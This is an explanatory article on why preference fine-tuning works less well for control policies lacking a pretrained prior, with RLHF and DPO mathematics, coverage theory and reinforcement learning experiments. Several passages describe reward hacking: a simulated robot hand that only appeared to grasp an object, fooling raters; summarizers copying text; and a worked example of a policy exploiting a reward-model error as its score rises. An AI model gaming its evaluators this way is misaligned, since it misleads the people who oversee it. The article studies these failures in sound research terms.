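# Why preference fine-tuning works less well for control policies without a rich pretrained prior

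## What are preference fine-tuning, control policies and pretrained priors?

Preference fine-tuning adjusts an existing AI model using judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Its best-known use is in chatbots. Developers start from a language model that has learned to continue text, show people pairs of its answers, and shift the model towards the kind people pick. The two main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first turns the comparisons into a learned score, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons directly.

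A control policy is a model that repeatedly maps observations to actions in a physical or simulated environment. It might turn camera images into joint movements for a robot arm, or screen pixels into button presses in a game. Researchers trained control policies on human comparisons before they trained chatbots that way, but the method became widely used with chatbots. A popular explanation is that language models start preference training with a rich pretrained prior, meaning the distribution of behaviour a model has learned from broad data, while control policies often start with little or no prior. The AI researcher Shunyu Yao argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that language pretraining created good priors for chatting but less good ones for controlling computers or playing video games, because those activities are further from internet text.

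The claim that preference fine-tuning works less well for control policies without a rich pretrained prior may well be right, but it combines several ideas. Separating them requires some familiarity with the training pipeline and a little mathematics.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, produced two sentences about Bush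 and stopped.

The classic recipe for that further training comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built out of its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps after pretraining:

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model trains to copy them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
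2. Contractors rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. A reward model learns from the rankings to predict which output people would prefer.
3. The model generates answers to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then raises the probability of answers that score well. This step needs no new human labels.

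Labelers ended up preferring the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Those are small datasets for such a large change in behaviour. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Lambert calls a similar idea the elicitation interpretation, and writes that effective RLHF requires a strong starting point. But Lambert also limits the idea, since developers now spend far more compute after pretraining than they did in 2022, much of it on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. Elicitation probably describes only the training methods that use less compute. Preference fine-tuning, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and subtle preference,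 is closer to those methods.

### Acting in a loop

In CartPole, a standard textbook control problem, a cart on a track must keep a pole upright. At each step the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and angular velocity) and outputs a push left or right. Physics then determines the next four numbers. A bad push leaves the pole at a worse angle, and the policy has to act from there.

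One run of a policy is a rollout, and the record of it is a trajectory, $\tau$. Its probability is

$$\rho_0(s_0)\times\big[\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\big]\times\big[\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\big]\times\cdots$$

with one bracket for each step of the run. Here $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting situation. In the first bracket, $\pi(a_0\mid s_0)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_0$ in situation $s_0$, and $p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)$ is the probability that the environment then moves to situation $s_1$. Later brackets work the same way. Training changes only $\pi$. The environment's share of the product stays as it is, and for a real robot nobody can write it down exactly.

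A language model also produces its output step by step, but its environment is trivial while it writes. As Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, note, the transitions are known and deterministic: each new token simply joins the text so far. In the standard setup the finished answer does not determine the next prompt either, so the whole answer can count as one action with one score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the environment in RLHF partly social, because the reward comes from human judgement. (Language models that browse the web or operate software do act in a loop, which blurs the line.)

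Traditional reinforcement learning starts from random weights, so a new CartPole policy pushes the cart at random. Trial and error can improve this policy because random pushes sometimes keep the pole up a moment longer. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) judge that trial and error from random weights usually fails in the large 3D worlds of modern console games, even when the goal is clear. They therefore first train their game agent to imitate recorded human play, as a counterpart to language pretraining. Control policies can thus have a pretrained prior, though many do not.

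### The mathematics of preferring one behaviour

Let $x$ stand for a prompt or situation and $y$ for a behaviour, which could be a written answer or a short stretch of a trajectory. RLHF and DPO usually assume that each behaviour has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that people pick the higher-scoring behaviour more often, though not always. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, gives the probability that one behaviour beats another. If their scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first wins with probability

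$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. For control behaviour, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), take the score of a video clip to be the sum of the predicted rewards at each of its steps.

To fit a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, developers minimize

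$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all comparisons. The loss falls as the model assigns winners higher scores than losers.

The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximize expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

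The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the policy that training started from. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over outputs from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

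Each behaviour's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is literally the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and the tuned policy is the posterior.

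The formula fits a single choice, such as a written answer. When the environment is partly random, a policy cannot choose its whole trajectory, so the formula applies to each action instead, with $r$ replaced by the reward, minus penalties, that the policy can expect from that action onwards.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around. Solved for the reward, it reads

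$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both behaviours in a comparison, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, with $\pi_\theta$ as the policy in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

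DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, but it still needs a reference policy, which appears in both fractions of its loss. When no suitable reference is available, Rafailov and colleagues first make one by training a model to reproduce the preferred answers.

### Two answers, with numbers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The reference policy gives A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

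Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters pick A over B with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. For the tuned policy, A's weight is $0.2\times e^{2}\approx 1.48$ and B's is $0.8\times e^{0}=0.8$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL from reference | Reward minus 0.5 × KL |
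|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the reference unchanged | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Solution of the formula | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Always give A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Always giving the better answer scores no higher on this objective than leaving the model unchanged, because the penalty cancels the gain in reward. DPO gives the same result as the formula. The difference inside its loss is $0.5\ln(0.65/0.2)-0.5\ln(0.35/0.8)\approx 1$, which is the gap between the two rewards.

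If the reference probability of A is instead 1 in 10,000 and everything else stays the same, the tuned policy produces A about 7 times in 10,000. The raters like A as much as before, but the policy still almost never produces it. If the starting probability is zero, no finite reward can raise it.

### From simulated robots to text, and back again

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested preference-based training on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy to maximize the reward it predicted. The objective had no penalty for moving away from a pretrained policy because there wasn't one. The method learned many of the tasks.

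Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from a pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and added the KL penalty. When the task was to continue a passage in a chosen style, a model tuned on 5,000 comparisons produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed in 2022. Researchers have since applied the method to robots again, this time with pretraining. For instance, *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) applies preference learning to a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text.

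The starting policy, the penalty and the kind of task all changed between 2017 and 2019, so we can't tell from this history alone whether the prior or the other changes made the difference.

### Four claims in one

The explanation, as people usually give it, contains four claims that experiments can test separately:

1. Selection: the prior gives preference training something to select from. If the starting policy sometimes does the right thing, comparisons can make it do so more often. If it never does, raters have nothing to pick.
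2. Anchoring: the prior gives the policy something worth staying close to. A KL penalty that ties a chatbot to fluent text preserves fluency, and one that ties a robot to random twitching preserves twitching.
3. Scarcity: human comparisons of control behaviour are few and expensive. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, were already warning that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task was too many for real-world problems.
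4. Deception: raters can be wrong about what they see, as when a simulated robot hand moved between the camera and an object and only appeared to grasp it.

Selection and anchoring are claims about the prior, while scarcity and deception are claims about human feedback and could each affect even a robot with excellent pretraining. Deception also occurs outside robotics. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A fooled rater in a robotics experiment is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a missing prior caused the problem.

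The claims interact. For example, a reward model that starts from a pretrained policy may need fewer comparisons, so a better prior could ease the scarcity of preference data. But two kinds of experiment can largely separate the claims. One gives a control policy a prior and checks which difficulties go away. The other replaces the human with a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparison queries from a known reward. Its answers cost almost nothing and don't depend on the camera angle, so any difficulty that remains must be caused by something other than expensive or mistaken raters.

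## Why does it matter what the policy can already do before tuning?

Preference fine-tuning usually compares two behaviours sampled from the policy being trained, so selecting the wanted behaviour depends on how often the policy already produces it. If a robot arm never picks up the cup, none of its rollouts can be preferred for doing so.

### Twenty decisions in a row

Suppose a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. A policy that gets each decision right 90% of the time succeeds in $0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$ of its rollouts, while one that gets each right half the time succeeds in about one rollout in a million. The table assumes 30-second rollouts.

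| Chance of getting each decision right | Rollouts that succeed | Average robot time per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 43 minutes |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 10 hours |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 9.5 days |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 year |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% per decision cuts the wait for a success from a year to under two weeks. So a prior can be very useful without being good at the task, as long as it makes success common enough for someone to see it.

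Real tasks are more complicated than this. A robot that fumbles a grasp may get another try, which improves its chance of success, or it may knock the object into an unfamiliar position, which makes another mistake more likely.

A big qualification is that raters can often rank failures. If one rollout goes wrong at the third decision and another at the ninth, both fail, but a rater who can see the difference will pick the second. For the policy that is right half the time, half of all pairs contain exactly one rollout with a correct first decision, so a modest number of comparisons could teach that decision. The second decision then becomes learnable in the same way, and so on, so the policy can learn the 20 decisions one at a time instead of all at once. This is how the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues could learn from comparisons without any pretraining.

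Preference fine-tuning works only if raters can recognise progress and what they see as progress leads to success. A robot that pushes a cup closer to a shelf will appear to improve for a while, but it will never get the cup onto the shelf without learning to lift.

### Coverage, and what it costs to lack it

Researchers use the word coverage for how much probability the starting policy gives to the behaviour that is wanted. Foster and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient:

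$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned policy, which best balances reward against the KL penalty, and $\sup$ means the largest value over all prompts and responses. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the starting policy to get a good one by chance, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. If only one sequence of 20 decisions works and the ideal policy nearly always finds it, the coefficient is about 8 for the 90% policy and about a million for the 50% policy.

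The coefficient also depends on how far the ideal policy moves, so poor coverage does more harm when developers want a large change in behaviour. With $\beta=0.5$, the earlier answer that started at 1 in 10,000 became only about seven times as likely, and the coefficient is about 7. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy gives that answer 69% of the time, and the coefficient is about 6,900. In general, the coefficient cannot exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.

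Tuning requires both feedback and computation. Feedback is the number of responses somebody has to score, and Foster and colleagues count computation as the number of responses drawn from the model. An ordinary online version of DPO repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, gets them scored and updates, so it needs a score for every response it draws. In the worst case, both counts are at least roughly the smaller of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

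Active exploration can reduce the amount of feedback needed. An algorithm called XPO adds a bonus to DPO that encourages novel responses. The feedback it needs grows in proportion to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the ideal policy. This bound does not depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to carry out XPO's optimization efficiently in general.

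Foster and colleagues prove that coverage cannot disappear from the computation as well. Unless an algorithm gets a sizeable share of all possible responses scored, the number of samples it must draw is, in the worst case, roughly at least

$$T_{\mathrm{comp}}\gtrsim\min\big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}.$$

The proof considers a single prompt with one good response among a huge number of others. The starting policy almost never produces the good response, and neither does any tuned policy unless its parameters point in nearly the right direction. The algorithm can either search blindly through the parameters, which takes time exponential in $d$, or keep drawing from the starting policy until the good response appears.

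They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs little feedback and whose computation is in line with this limit. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting policy but requests scores only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored, so the number of scored pairs stays bounded however many it draws. It then fits a reward model, uses the model to filter further samples from the starting policy, and requests scores for some of those to fill the gaps.

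These theorems are about language models that produce one response to a prompt. They also assume linear softmax policies, which are roughly networks with every layer frozen except the last. The feedback is a numerical score, although the algorithms extend to comparisons.

Extending this to robots is an inference, but a fairly natural one. For a chatbot, it makes sense to draw a million responses and ask people about a few hundred, because a computer can generate responses much faster than people can judge them. A physical robot has to act out every sample. If something like the lower bound holds for robots, even clever exploration can't eliminate the robot time this takes, and poor coverage would be a much bigger problem for a robot than for a chatbot.

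Under an extra assumption about the form of the ideal policy, Foster and colleagues can also replace the coefficient for whole responses with one for single tokens. In the example with 20 decisions at 50% each, this would lower the coefficient from a million to 2. Their method explores step by step, so it needs to return to a partial response to try other continuations. This is trivial with text, and many simulators allow it, but with a real robot someone would have to put the arm and every object back where they were.

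*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that pretraining a language model to predict the next token pushes it towards good coverage, even though nobody trains for coverage directly. Coverage also improves faster with data than the usual measure of prediction error does. The result applies to maximum likelihood training more generally, so behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, might similarly improve a robot policy's coverage, but a network with random weights has had no such training.

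### DPO needs more coverage than online RLHF

RLHF and DPO aim at the same ideal policy, but DPO needs broader coverage to reach it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage, which means the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ must stay below some constant for every policy $\pi$. For online RLHF, which samples from the policy as it trains, that bound only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

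Suppose the dataset compares only responses A and B, and A usually wins. For these comparisons, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A 60% and B 40% therefore has the same loss as one that gives A 6%, B 4% and the remaining 90% to a response C that nobody has rated. In online RLHF, C would show up in the samples and the KL penalty would push its probability back down. Song and colleagues show that a policy trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from the reference. Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. It beat DPO on summarization and general chat benchmarks.

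DPO can also collect fresh comparisons as it goes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, find that this improves coverage along the way. Each update makes good responses more common, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative. In their setting, which again uses linear softmax policies, the number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like

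$$C\ln(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{ with fresh batches},\qquad C/\varepsilon^2\ \text{ with a fixed dataset from the starting policy},$$

where $C$ is a related measure of coverage. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the factors multiplying $C$ are about 5 and 10,000.

That is an enormous saving, but $C$ appears in both expressions. The first batch still comes from the starting policy, and it has to be large enough, given that policy's coverage, for improvement to begin. If the result carries over to robots, a policy that almost never succeeds can't skip that batch.

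### Training from zero

Worst-case theorems can overstate the difficulty of ordinary problems, so experiments that train language models on tasks they always fail are a useful check. Most of these experiments score answers automatically, so rater error and expense can't explain the results, just as they can't with a scripted teacher.

Many of them use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. Answer $i$ receives the advantage

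$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the rest. If every answer fails, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and that problem contributes nothing to the update. Human comparisons have a counterpart. When two failures look equally bad, the rater's choice is a coin flip.

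*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this problem with a path-finding task. A graph has a centre with 10 arms, each 10 nodes long, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the end of a particular arm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never got it right before training, and its success rate stayed at zero with plain reinforcement learning and with three methods meant to help when rewards are scarce, including two that score individual reasoning steps. On a smaller graph with three arms of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success, it learned the task with all four methods.

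The step scores failed because they were all zero. Each score measured how often a model succeeded when it continued from an intermediate point, and it never did. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to produce the scores. About half or more of the steps now had a nonzero score, but the trained model drifted into repeating characters and still solved nothing.

Adding easier problems did work. When half the training set consisted of graphs with five arms of five nodes, the model learned the hard task too, with no change to the algorithm. Much easier graphs didn't help. With two-armed graphs in the mix, for instance, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. Including every difficulty also worked, which is convenient because it's hard to know the right one in advance.

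The best evidence that partial failures can get learning started comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They adapted Manufactoria, an old puzzle game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen any in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none in 128 attempts each, and training with pass/fail rewards did not improve its performance.

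Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed, much as a rater might rank two failed attempts. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct. When they switched back to pass/fail rewards from that point, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had made complete success just common enough for pass/fail training to work. On a harder family of puzzles, the same recipe never produced a complete solution, so being able to rank failures does not guarantee that training will succeed.

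Software agents are closer to control policies, because they act, observe the result and act again. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to fix bugs in code, and one model averaged 84 turns per attempt. When every attempt at a task failed, a larger model picked a point in one failed attempt and wrote a few short continuations, from which the smaller model tried to finish. Continuations that led to at least one success became training examples. Among tasks that the smaller model had initially failed, it later solved 18.9% when trained this way and 8.1% when trained with plain reinforcement learning.

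The 8.1% result shows that progress on some tasks can carry over to others that started at zero. The better result, though, relied on restoring the software environment to a saved state mid-attempt, an option a physical robot lacks.

### Does reinforcement learning amplify or create?

A missing prior is a hard limit if training can only strengthen what the starting policy already does, but it might just mean a slower start if training can create new behaviour. Researchers have argued about which is true since 2025, mostly using language models that solve mathematics and programming problems.

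The case for amplification rests largely on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts before training. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Training has raised pass@1 from 2% to 45% but lowered pass@256 from over 99% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern across several model families. Trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but their starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct reasoning easier to sample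 but did not add new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, at least on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model could guess a correct answer in 128 tries, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models could solve. The starting model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

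Later work supports them in part. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though longer training did add modest improvements in reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model answer competition problems, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. The untrained model evidently already had most of what the trained model needed.

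But there are now good examples of reinforcement learning producing new strategies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then gave it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into a single valid step, a kind of step its pretraining data never contained. They found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits.

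*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a gain on a more practical task, writing formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was narrowing as attempts increased, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of those 33 with more attempts, but the result clearly differs from the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

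These results conflict less than they seem to, because in each success on the "create" side, the model either could already solve some of the problems or was given another way to start learning. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the training problems came from the easiest level, and the untrained model could solve half of the test problems at that level within 64 attempts. Sun and colleagues needed to give partial credit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that plain reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models. When they first trained each model on a few of a teacher model's worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, average pass@256 after reinforcement learning was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models.

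All of a network's behaviour depends on the same parameters, so rewarding a short solution can make a longer one more likely, even if the model has never sampled the longer one. In practice, the problem is usually that success is too rare to appear during training, not that its probability is exactly zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests that conflicting findings often come from differences in how well the starting model fits the task.

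Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, makes that suggestion measurable by separating whether a starting model ever produces complete solutions from whether it can carry out the individual steps. If it can do both, training amplifies the solutions it already produces. If it can do only the steps, it still has to learn to combine them. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs more examples before reinforcement learning can help.

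Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (so that 9 becomes 2). Three small language models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw them combined. Qu then trained the models with pass/fail rewards on problems that combined both operations in two to four steps. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on new problems.

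| Model and earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, separate operations only | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0% | 48% |

Knowing every step was not enough for reinforcement learning to work on the two Qwen models. It did work on Gemma, even though Gemma had solved none of the test problems beforehand. According to the training logs, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and those few successes among 128,000 attempts were enough for it to start improving.

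The experiment is small and artificial, and Qu acknowledges that it doesn't show that measuring individual steps improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions. Still, it suggests that a starting policy must sometimes succeed completely, though these successes can be extremely rare.

Extremely rare successes may still be too rare for a robot to learn from. At 30 seconds an attempt, six successes in 128,000 attempts is about one a week for a robot running nonstop. If Qu's result carries over, a robot that has learned to reach, grasp and lift separately could still learn nothing from pass/fail feedback until it sometimes does all three in order.

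## What does staying close to the starting policy protect against?

Preference fine-tuning can fail even when good behaviour is easy to find, because the reward model is always wrong somewhere. It is trained on people's comparisons of a small sample of behaviours and has to extrapolate to the rest. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the reward model badly overrates. The score can keep rising while the behaviour gets worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

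The KL penalty discourages behaviour that the starting policy rarely produces. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons why this helps a language model. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on, and close to text of reasonable quality.

### One mistake in the reward model

Suppose a robot can handle a cup well, carelessly, or in a way that exploits an error in the reward model. The reward model correctly scores good handling at 1 and careless handling at 0, but it scores the exploit at 2 when its true reward is 0. An informative starting policy handles the cup well in 30% of attempts, uses the exploit in one attempt in 10,000, and is careless in the rest.

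With $\beta=0.5$, the solution formula multiplies the starting probabilities of good, careless and exploitative handling by $e^2$, $e^0$ and $e^4$. The resulting weights are about 2.22, 0.70 and 0.005, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table. The last row uses a uniform starting policy, which picks each of the three with equal probability.

| Starting policy | $\beta$ | Good | Careless | Exploit | Average score from the reward model |
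|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | before tuning | 30% | 69.99% | 0.01% | 0.30 |
| Informative | 0.5 | 76% | 24% | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| Informative | 0.25 | 94% | 4% | 1.7% | 0.98 |
| Informative | 0.1 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 1.88 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 12% | 2% | 87% | 1.85 |

Only the starting policy differs between the second row, where the mistaken reward model is harmless, and the last row, where it is ruinous. But the protection disappears if the penalty is too weak. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 improves the robot's behaviour, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes it much worse. The average score rises both times, so a developer watching only the score would not notice that the behaviour had deteriorated.

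The odds between the exploit and good handling explain both effects:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{good})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{good})}\times e^{(2-1)/\beta}.$$

Under the informative policy, the odds of the exploit against good handling start at 1 to 3,000. Tuning multiplies these odds by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when it is 0.1, and the exploit becomes more likely than good handling once $\beta$ falls below about 0.125. The uniform policy starts with even odds, so tuning makes the exploit more likely than good handling at every $\beta$.

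A real robot moving at random would rarely produce good handling or an elaborate exploit, and it would not produce good handling much more often than the exploit.

### Distribution collapse and the Bayesian reading

At least for text, the penalty would still be needed even with a perfect reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, which they call distribution collapse. A storytelling model, for example, should not tell the same story every time, even if it's the best one. They also list earlier work in which training on reward alone made text less fluent or less varied, in tasks including translation, dialogue and code generation.

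The penalty changes what training aims at. If $\pi^*$ is the policy given by the solution formula, the penalized objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy being trained, maximizing the left side means moving $\pi$ as close as possible to $\pi^*$. Because $\pi^*$ is a distribution over answers, a policy that always gave the single best answer would usually not match it.

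The Bayesian reading of the solution formula also explains the cup example. With a small $\beta$, the reward model's scores count as overwhelming evidence, which is a mistake if the reward model is wrong. A uniform prior gives every action the same probability, so the resulting policy ranks actions exactly as the reward model does for any $\beta$.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution rather than because it maximizes reward. They point out that reinforcement learning without the KL term tends to degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. They admit that the Bayesian view helps little with practical choices such as training settings.

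Collapse is probably a smaller problem for robots, since a robot may need only one reliable way to pick up a cup. The penalty can also do harm when the starting policy is poor. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from an analysis of planning tasks that the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalization when the starting model is capable, but can hinder learning when it is weak.

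### Staying close to a random policy

If the reference policy chooses uniformly among $N$ actions, the penalty reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log N-H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. Penalizing this divergence therefore just rewards randomness. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, note that it gives the same objective, up to a constant, as soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for training control policies. The randomness is useful because it makes the policy explore. But it contains no information about what people consider normal, careful or safe.

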